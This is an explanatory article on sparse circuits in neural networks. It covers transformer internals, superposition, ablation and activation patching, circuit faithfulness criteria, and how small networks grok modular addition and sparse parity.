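# Sparse circuits in neural networks, from small grokked models to large language models

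## What a circuit is and how a proposed one is tested

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that accounts for one of the network's behaviours, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers. Training sets a network's weights (the numbers that multiply its internal signals) automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure the network ends up using. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this procedure. Its researchers have looked for circuits in tiny networks that learn addition modulo a prime, and in much larger ones such as GPT-2 small (a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024). A proposed circuit is a hypothesis, which researchers test by interfering with the network and measuring how its output changes.

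### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the description of a transformer's internals that most circuit research now uses.

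An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. Nothing else happens to the stream, so at any depth it is simply the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written:

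$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} \mathrm{head}_h(x_i) + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream entering layer $i$, and $x_i^{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the stream after that layer's attention heads have written to it. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Because the contributions add, a researcher can replace one and leave the rest of the sum unchanged.

Attention heads move information between token positions. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers, 144 altogether. A head does two separable things. Its query-key part decides where to look: it compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector at that position and each earlier one, and converts the matches into attention weights that sum to one. Its output-value part decides what to copy, and is a fixed linear map from the stream at the source position to whatever the head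 adds at the current position. If $A_{t,s}$ is the attention that position $t$ pays to position $s$, the head writes

$$\sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s, \qquad A_{t,s} \propto \exp\!\left(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s\right)$$

at position $t$, apart from a scaling constant in the exponent.

The MLP layers process each position separately. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function that mostly suppresses negative values, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions (3,072 against 768 in GPT-2 small).

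After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so it is a convenient measure of a choice between two answers. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences and measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

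### From image models to language models

The term "circuit" came from work on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons, or weighted combinations of neurons within a layer, and whose edges are the weights between nodes in adjacent layers. One circuit detects cars, using wheel detectors at the bottom of a patch of the image and window detectors at the top. Another detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues read these algorithms directly off the weights. As a test, they proposed that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing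 its weights will do.

Limiting connections to adjacent layers is too narrow for a transformer, because the residual stream lets any component influence every later one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues applied the approach to transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Wang and colleagues then gave the looser definition that is now usual. They treated the model as a computational graph, whose nodes can be heads, neurons and embeddings and whose edges are the interactions between them, and defined a circuit as any subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They noted that this is coarser than the 2020 definition, in which a node is a meaningful feature. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that most automated methods use, in which a component that reads a sum $a + b$ from the stream has one edge from $a$ and one from $b$. By the paper's counts,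 GPT-2 small has about 32,500 such edges.

How small a circuit looks depends heavily on what counts as a node. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John task contains 26 heads, or 18% of the heads in the model. They also gave its size as 1.1%, counting pairs of a head and a token position, because the circuit uses each head at only about one position in the sentence. One head of GPT-2 small has as many weights as 128 of its neurons, so 26 heads have about as many weights as 3,300 neurons. Features have no such fixed size. Researchers usually have to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find them, and the number of candidate nodes depends on how wide they make that network. Other methods split the weight matrices into components and use those as nodes. A circuit's node count or percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the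 nodes are and how many there are in total.

"Sparse" also has several meanings. A circuit is sparse if it has few nodes or edges compared with the full graph. A weight matrix is sparse if most of its entries are zero. Ordinary training does not produce such matrices, but some researchers now impose this sparsity. Activations are sparse if few units are active on any one input, even if every unit is active on some input. Networks that learn modular addition can also be sparse in frequency. Their weights, written as sums of sine and cosine waves, use only a handful of the available frequencies, although hardly any individual weight is zero. None of these properties guarantees the others. For example, Wang and colleagues found a fairly small circuit in GPT-2 small, which has dense weights.

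### Features and superposition

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three more exact definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network has learned but humans have not discovered. The third, which the paper tentatively adopts, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though the paper acknowledges that this is slightly circular. In practice, researchers look for features as directions. If features with values $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ have directions $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is approximately $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \cdots$.

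Some directions are single neurons, but other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to read circuits from weights. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

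Superposition is the leading explanation. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, as long as some interference between them is acceptable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

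*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a still smaller case that shows why rarity helps. Two features are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently, and the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$ stores both. A positive $h$ is read as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second. This works except when both features are on, since then $h = 0$ and the readout misses both. With $p = 0.01$ that happens on one input in 10,000, and the readout explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$, about 99%, of each feature's variance. A linear readout explains at most half, however rare the features are. So a network may still represent a feature that a linear probe reads badly.

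Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features lie along perpendicular directions, rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are still perpendicular. They therefore define superposition as overlap between feature directions that still allows some decoder to recover the features.

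The residual stream is harder to interpret than the neurons. Rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so its individual coordinates have no special meaning. The stream also carries the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues estimate the ratio at about 100 to 1 halfway through a 50-layer model.

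### Ablation

To test whether a node matters, researchers ablate it by overwriting its activation and observing the effect on the output. They must choose what value to write instead. Suppose a head writes 12 along some direction when the right answer is "Mary" and 8 when it is "John", and the two answers are equally common.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with 0, a value the head never produces. Later layers may rely on its usual output of around 10 as a constant offset, so zeroing it can do more damage than removing only what the head contributes to the choice of name. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy, perhaps for this reason. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 10, which removes what varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on a different input. On a "Mary" sentence,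 for example, it would use the 8 from a "John" sentence, which is wrong for that sentence but is a value the head normally produces.

Mean ablation also requires choosing which inputs to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, because averaging over sentences of the Mary-and-John type would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is most of what the task needs. They averaged separately for each template to keep the grammar intact. The choice of inputs can greatly affect the result. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps 67 heads and replaces the output of all the others at the position where the model answers. When the replacements were averages over natural text, the kept heads preserved none of the behaviour, and the margin in favour of the right answer fell from 1.13 nats (units of natural logarithm) to below zero.

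### Activation patching

Activation patching is resample ablation used as a measuring instrument. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, except that one node receives its stored clean activation. With $LD$ for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the share of the difference that the patch restores is

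$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the clean run gives "Paris" a logit of 15 and "Rome" 11, a difference of 4. The corrupted run gives 10 and 12, a difference of −2. If the patched run gives 13 and 12, then $R = (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5$, so patching this one node closes half of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. $R$ can fall below 0, when patching the node makes the right answer less favored than in the corrupted run, or rise above 1. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses the same ratio for models that read bar charts, with the log-probability of a whole answer in place of a single logit.

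Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both of these are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so any node that handles English or locations in general will score zero. The results also depend on the corruption method. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the subject of the sentence with adding random noise to its embedding. Adding noise produced a peak effect in the MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping did, and they suspect that the noise puts the model in states it never normally enters.

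The direction of patching also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a node is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the node is necessary to maintain it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two logic gates to show that these tests can give different results. If a node C needs both A and B, noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising A is enough to restore the behaviour, but noising A has no effect because B is still clean. Patching one node at a time in only one direction can therefore miss part of the structure. Path patching is a refinement that changes what a node sends to one chosen recipient and leaves its other effects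 alone.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Patching nodes one at a time suggests a circuit, but researchers still need to test the circuit as a whole. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for this. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit $C$ alone reproduces the full model $M$. If $F$ measures performance on the task, $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. "Interpretability in the Wild" reported a gap of 0.46 for its circuit, compared with a full-model score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

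That is not enough. For example, suppose a model has two redundant nodes, A and B, and its output is a logit difference of 4 if either node works and 0 if neither does. Someone proposes that the circuit is A.

| Nodes knocked out | Full model | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful when nothing is knocked out. If A is knocked out, the model can still use B, but the proposed circuit has no components left. Completeness excludes such circuits by requiring the gap $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of $C$, so that the circuit and the model behave similarly when the same components are knocked out of both. The gap reaches 4 for {A} and is always 0 for {A, B}.

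Minimality requires every node in the circuit to contribute to its output. Removing a single node doesn't always reveal its contribution, since removing A from {A, B} leaves the output unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the tester to remove other nodes first. A node $v$ meets the criterion if there is some set $K$ of other circuit nodes for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Once B is removed, removing A takes the output from 4 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit. Many studies skip this criterion, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit in the literature is often just a sufficient collection of components, with no claim that it is the smallest.

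Checking completeness in this sense takes a lot of computation, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Later work mostly uses a faster test with the same name. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores faithfulness and completeness on a scale where the fully ablated model gets 0 and the intact model gets 1. Faithfulness is the score of the circuit alone, which should be 1, and completeness is the score of the model with the circuit removed, which should be 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats the effect of removing the circuit as "necessity", and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls it "kill".

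In Wang and colleagues' terms, this checks a single subset, $K = C$. It catches the toy case above, where removing {A} leaves the model at full strength, but it can miss a backup node that depends on another part of the circuit. Suppose the output needs a node E together with either A or a backup D, and the proposed circuit is {A, E}. Removing both A and E eliminates the behaviour, so the circuit gets a perfect score, even though removing A alone would have revealed D.

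The simpler kind of redundancy occurs in real networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examined 16 circuits of 20 neurons each, found on prompts in the style of children's stories. On their own, the circuits gave the correct word an average of 1.01 times the probability that the full network gave it. (The ratio can exceed 1 when the excluded neurons, on balance, suppress the correct word.) Removing a circuit left a median of 12% of the full network's probability. For some prompts, though, removing a small circuit that reproduced the prediction still left much of the probability, so other neurons must support the same word.

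Each of these scores depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in any such test: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether to patch the circuit or its complement. They compared seven well-known studies and found no two that made the same choices. Seemingly minor changes shifted the scores considerably, so a circuit that scores 95% in one study is not necessarily better than one that scores 87% in another. Comparing scores within one set-up is safer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit ranks above its random sets.

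Even a high score on a sensible test shows only that a proposed circuit reproduces the model's outputs. Shi and colleagues distinguish this from mechanistic faithfulness, a stronger claim that requires the account to also predict what happens inside the model, and at its output, under interventions it was not fitted to. The difference matters in practice, since Chen and colleagues found two subgraphs of GPT-2 small that both perform the Mary-and-John task perfectly but share only 4.1% of their combined edges.

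## Modular addition and sparse parity: circuits in small networks that generalise late

Researchers understand a few circuits in very small networks almost completely. The best-known ones perform addition modulo a prime $p$. Given two integers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$, the network must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 gives 1. This task is much narrower than the arithmetic that large language models do. It has only $p^2$ possible inputs, so researchers can train a network on some of them, test it on all the others, and compare what it has learned with the mathematics of the task.

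### Grokking

Networks trained on such tasks often generalise late. At first the network answers its training questions perfectly but does badly on test questions, which usually means it has memorised the answers. Thousands of training steps later, test accuracy rises steeply to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this effect, known as grokking, in 2022.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network computes. It is a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, or roughly 230,000 weights. It takes three tokens as input, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. The modulus is 113, so there are 12,769 possible pairs of $a$ and $b$. They trained the network on 30% of these pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes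 through the training data), with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and test accuracy followed after around 10,000 epochs. All five runs from different random starting points showed the same delay.

### Adding by rotation

The network's embedding places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, and stores the angle as its cosine and sine. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which is how many times the angle goes round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to $p$. Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ give the same circle, so $p=113$ allows 56 different circles.

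The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers. If $\phi_a = w_k a$ and $\phi_b = w_k b$ are the two angles, these layers approximate the standard identities for the cosine and sine of their sum, which is $w_k(a+b)$:

$$\cos(\phi_a+\phi_b) = \cos\phi_a\cos\phi_b - \sin\phi_a\sin\phi_b$$

$$\sin(\phi_a+\phi_b) = \sin\phi_a\cos\phi_b + \cos\phi_a\sin\phi_b$$

The division by $p$ needs no separate step, because adding $p$ to the sum turns the angle through $k$ full circles and leaves it where it was. Finally, the output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$, using $\cos(x-y) = \cos x\cos y + \sin x \sin y$, and add up the results over the set $K$ of frequencies in use:

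$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k \in K} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The $\alpha_k$ are positive weights.

Take $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$. At $k=1$ the two angles are 154.3° and 257.1°, with cosines −0.901 and −0.223 and sines 0.434 and −0.975. The first identity gives $0.201 + 0.423 = 0.623$ and the second gives $-0.097 + 0.878 = 0.782$. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle of the number 1. Comparing that angle with each candidate's angle gives the first row of scores below, and the other two frequencies give the next two rows.

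| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=2$ | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| $k=3$ | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Every frequency gives the right answer the top score, but each has different runners-up, so adding them widens the lead from 0.38 to 3.5.

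With $p=113$, a single frequency leaves only a tiny gap between the right answer's score and the next-highest scores. At $k=1$, the neighbours of the right answer score $\cos(2\pi/113) = 0.9985$, only about 0.0015 below it. To widen this gap to 10 logits, the network would have to multiply its output by about 6,500, which requires large weights that weight decay penalises. Every other single frequency gives the same gap. At $k=14$, for example, the next-highest scores belong to the numbers 8 away from the right answer, because $14 \times 8$ is one less than 113. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Weighted equally, these frequencies give the right answer a score of 5, while the next-highest score is 2.59, for numbers 16 away.

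How many frequencies are enough? McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a bound for $m$ equally weighted frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every rival by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $p=113$, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. For a modulus of 113,000, the formula gives only ten. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned every available frequency.

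### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embedding, which rewrites it as a sum of waves in the input number. Only six of the 56 frequencies were non-negligible, and later parts of the network used five of those. The same five dominated the matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine at each of the five frequencies, reproduced that matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. A single term, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along each direction.

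The trigonometric identities require multiplication. An attention head can do this because it multiplies an attention weight by a value, and both can depend on the input. Two of the four heads are close to quadratic expressions in the sines and cosines of one frequency. The other two mainly amplify the embeddings. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression at one frequency explains over 85% of each neuron's variance.

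Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network depends on what they had measured in it, by replacing or removing parts of the computation and measuring the loss. Lower loss is better, and assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
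| Keep only the ten output directions | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | $0.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten output directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Few proposed circuits pass such a strict test. The Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small reproduces 87% of the model's score, whereas the modular addition network does slightly better when everything outside its circuit is removed.

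### The pizza algorithm

A network can also have circular embeddings and a few strong frequencies while using a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. They called the algorithm above the clock, because it adds numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In one model, they fixed the attention to weight every position equally, which prevents the heads from multiplying one input by the other. This model also learned circular embeddings and answered every question correctly, but its behaviour did not match the clock algorithm.

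It starts by averaging the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

so it lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the answer. All pairs with the same answer share this line, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, hence "pizza". The midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, depending on the sign of the first factor, so the next step has to ignore the sign. Absolute values do this, and ReLU neurons (which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero) can build them easily, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Differences of absolute values also double the angle, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$. The resulting logit is

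$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Only the first factor differs from the clock's logit, and it makes some questions harder than others. Modulo 7 at $k=1$, it is 1 for the pair (4, 4), 0.90 for (0, 1), 0.62 for (3, 5) and 0.22 for (2, 6), although all four pairs have the same answer. On a 12-hour dial, opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 average to the centre, which has no direction. Using several circles reduces the problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the pizza model's circles, accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the clock model.

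Two measurements distinguish the pizza algorithm from the clock. The first is how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. A pizza adds the embeddings first, so the responses should be identical, while in a clock the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The similarity was 99% in the model with fixed attention and 33% in the model with standard attention. The second measurement, distance irrelevance, is the spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that the difference determines the logit, as in a pizza. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with standard attention. When only one circle of the fixed-attention model remained, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula explained 75%.

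Such specific tests are necessary because the two formulas overlap so much. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that terms of the other type could still explain 81% of the logits' variance.

Attention and width together determine which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with fixed attention and varied the proportion. Networks learned the pizza algorithm when the share of ordinary attention was below a threshold, and the clock algorithm when it was above. The threshold was higher in wider networks, which they attribute to extra width making the linear layers more capable while each attention weight remains a single number. Some networks probably mix the two algorithms, using a clock at one frequency and a pizza at another.

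Many networks use neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm in a recognisable form. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. In some of the others, the embeddings of the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed therefore represents only some of the solutions training can produce.

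McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They looked at which numbers make a neuron fire. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so the response of a neuron tuned to it depends only on a number's remainder modulo 6. Modulo 67, the wave never repeats exactly, and the neuron fires on a set of numbers close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and combining a few leaves one candidate. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which remainders of 3 modulo 7 and 10 modulo 13 identify 10 among the numbers below 91. The same description fitted the neurons of clocks, pizzas and deeper networks. It is compatible with the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured, which concern how the layers calculate these sets.

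### What changes before test accuracy rises

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could look for it in copies of the network saved during training, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five final frequencies remain in the logits, so it is low if the circuit already works. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed. Removing them raises the loss only a little if the network relies on memorised answers, but a lot if it relies on the circuit.

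The measures divide training into three phases. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data. Training loss and excluded loss fell, while restricted loss stayed high. From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the circuit was forming while accuracy stayed the same. Test loss dropped only in the third phase, from epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000, as the sum of squared weights fell sharply and the memorised solution disappeared. A memorising network can give confident wrong answers to unseen questions, which may be why a nearly finished circuit had so little effect on test accuracy before the third phase.

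*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls grokking the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. It also points out that these measures are usually limited because researchers must analyse the finished mechanism before they can look for it in earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not have calculated either loss without knowing the five final frequencies, and they could not predict when the transition would happen.

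### Sparse parity

A similar takeover occurs among individual neurons in a second task, sparse parity. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) trained a network to output the product of three of its 40 inputs, each of which was +1 or −1. Nothing in the input indicates which three matter. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples. It too fitted its training data first and generalised later.

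To count the neurons the network was using, they removed neurons, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, for as long as every prediction stayed the same. The number left fell by orders of magnitude when the network grokked. In five runs the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. The weights of these neurons were about as large as those of the other neurons until shortly before the transition, then grew quickly while the rest slowly shrank. After the transition the small subnetwork alone reproduced the full network's test predictions, and the other neurons did worse than before.

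The sizes suggest what the subnetwork may compute. Three inputs have eight patterns of signs, and a network can recognise each with one neuron and then add up the votes. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons. They found no direct evidence that the trained networks work this way, and the match in size is their only argument for it. Four neurons would in fact be enough. If $X$ is the sum of the three relevant inputs, their product is

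$$1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(X-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(X+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-X-1)$$

where the constant 1 counts as a neuron. None of the runs ended with so few, so even a very sparse trained circuit need not be the smallest possible one.

The parity circuit is sparse in neurons, whereas the circuit for addition modulo 113 is sparse in frequencies and involves most of the MLP. Merrill and colleagues also warn against treating the earlier, dense network as a pure lookup table. In a transformer learning modular addition, test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs $(a,b)$ whose reverse $(b,a)$ was in the training data, so the network had apparently already learned that order doesn't matter.

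### Circuit efficiency

Why should the network replace a solution that already fits the training data? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer with a property that they call efficiency: how large the logits of a circuit are for a given parameter norm (the square root of its summed squared weights). Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

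where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. Even at 100% training accuracy, the first term keeps falling if the logits grow, because the network becomes more confident. The second term makes large weights costly. When two circuits both answer the training questions, training can therefore reduce the total by moving weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one. If the efficient circuit generalises and forms more slowly than the other, the result is grokking. In a simulation built from two lookup tables with adjustable strengths, the delay disappeared when both were equally quick to learn, and generalisation never came when the general one was less efficient.

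Under this theory, the general circuit should also become more efficient than the memorising circuit once the training data exceeds a critical amount, at which the two are equally efficient. This is because a memorising circuit needs additional weight for almost every new example, while a circuit that adds correctly needs none. Varma and colleagues tested this premise on addition modulo 113. The norm required for a given logit rose with the number of examples in networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, but stayed the same in networks that used the trigonometric solution.

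They then predicted two effects that nobody had reported. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised loses that ability when it continues to train on only a small part of its original data. In experiments, test accuracy dropped steeply to near zero once the remaining data fell below a threshold, even though the remaining examples still obeyed the addition rule and so did not contradict what the network had learned. As predicted, the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. In semi-grokking, two equally efficient circuits both contribute to the network's output, and test accuracy rises late but only part of the way. At least six of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples ended like this, including one at 83% test accuracy.

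Varma and colleagues made these predictions in advance, so they support the explanation better than a fit to known curves would. The explanation is still incomplete. It depends on weight decay, but other researchers have observed slower grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a further preference for efficient circuits. They also leave open why the general circuit takes longer to form.

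Not all networks separate so cleanly into two circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and a modulus of 23. When they were trained on 75% of the pairs, the memorising network already looked like a distorted version of the final solution, with many frequencies growing in each neuron. Weight decay then removed the surplus frequencies. The total weight norm kept growing during the first part of generalisation, whereas Nanda and colleagues saw it fall throughout the corresponding period.

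### How training selects frequencies

Which frequencies survive depends largely on the random starting weights. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, followed every frequency in the embedding from the beginning of training and found that only three to five lasted. Those that started stronger survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate. To check that this was causal, they changed the starting strength of only one frequency. It nearly always survived when it started much stronger than the rest, and rarely did when it started much weaker.

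He and colleagues explain how frequencies compete within a single neuron. At the start, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights contain every frequency at random strengths and phases (a phase is how far a wave is shifted). A frequency grows fastest when its outgoing phase is twice its incoming phase. The frequency that starts out strongest and closest to this alignment outgrows the others, so each neuron ends up with one frequency.

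Their analysis assumes that waves are the right components to examine. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive this from the training data instead. In a complete addition table, increasing $a$ by 1 moves all the answers along by one place. Waves are the patterns that such shifts leave unchanged except for a constant factor, so while the weights are small each frequency develops almost independently. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are a frequency's strengths in a neuron's weights for $a$, for $b$ and for the output, then $u$ grows at a rate of about $Cvw - \lambda u$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $C$ is a constant. The other two follow the same pattern. In the simplest case, with aligned phases and all three strengths equal to $x$,

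$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Cx^2 - \lambda x$$

so a frequency grows only if it starts above $\lambda/C$, and stronger ones grow proportionally faster. Weight decay thus sets a threshold for survival.

They also trained networks with 10% of the training labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the networks learned every label, including the false ones, and failed on the test questions. With moderate decay, the networks answered the test questions correctly and no longer reproduced the false labels. With twice as much decay, the networks did not converge.

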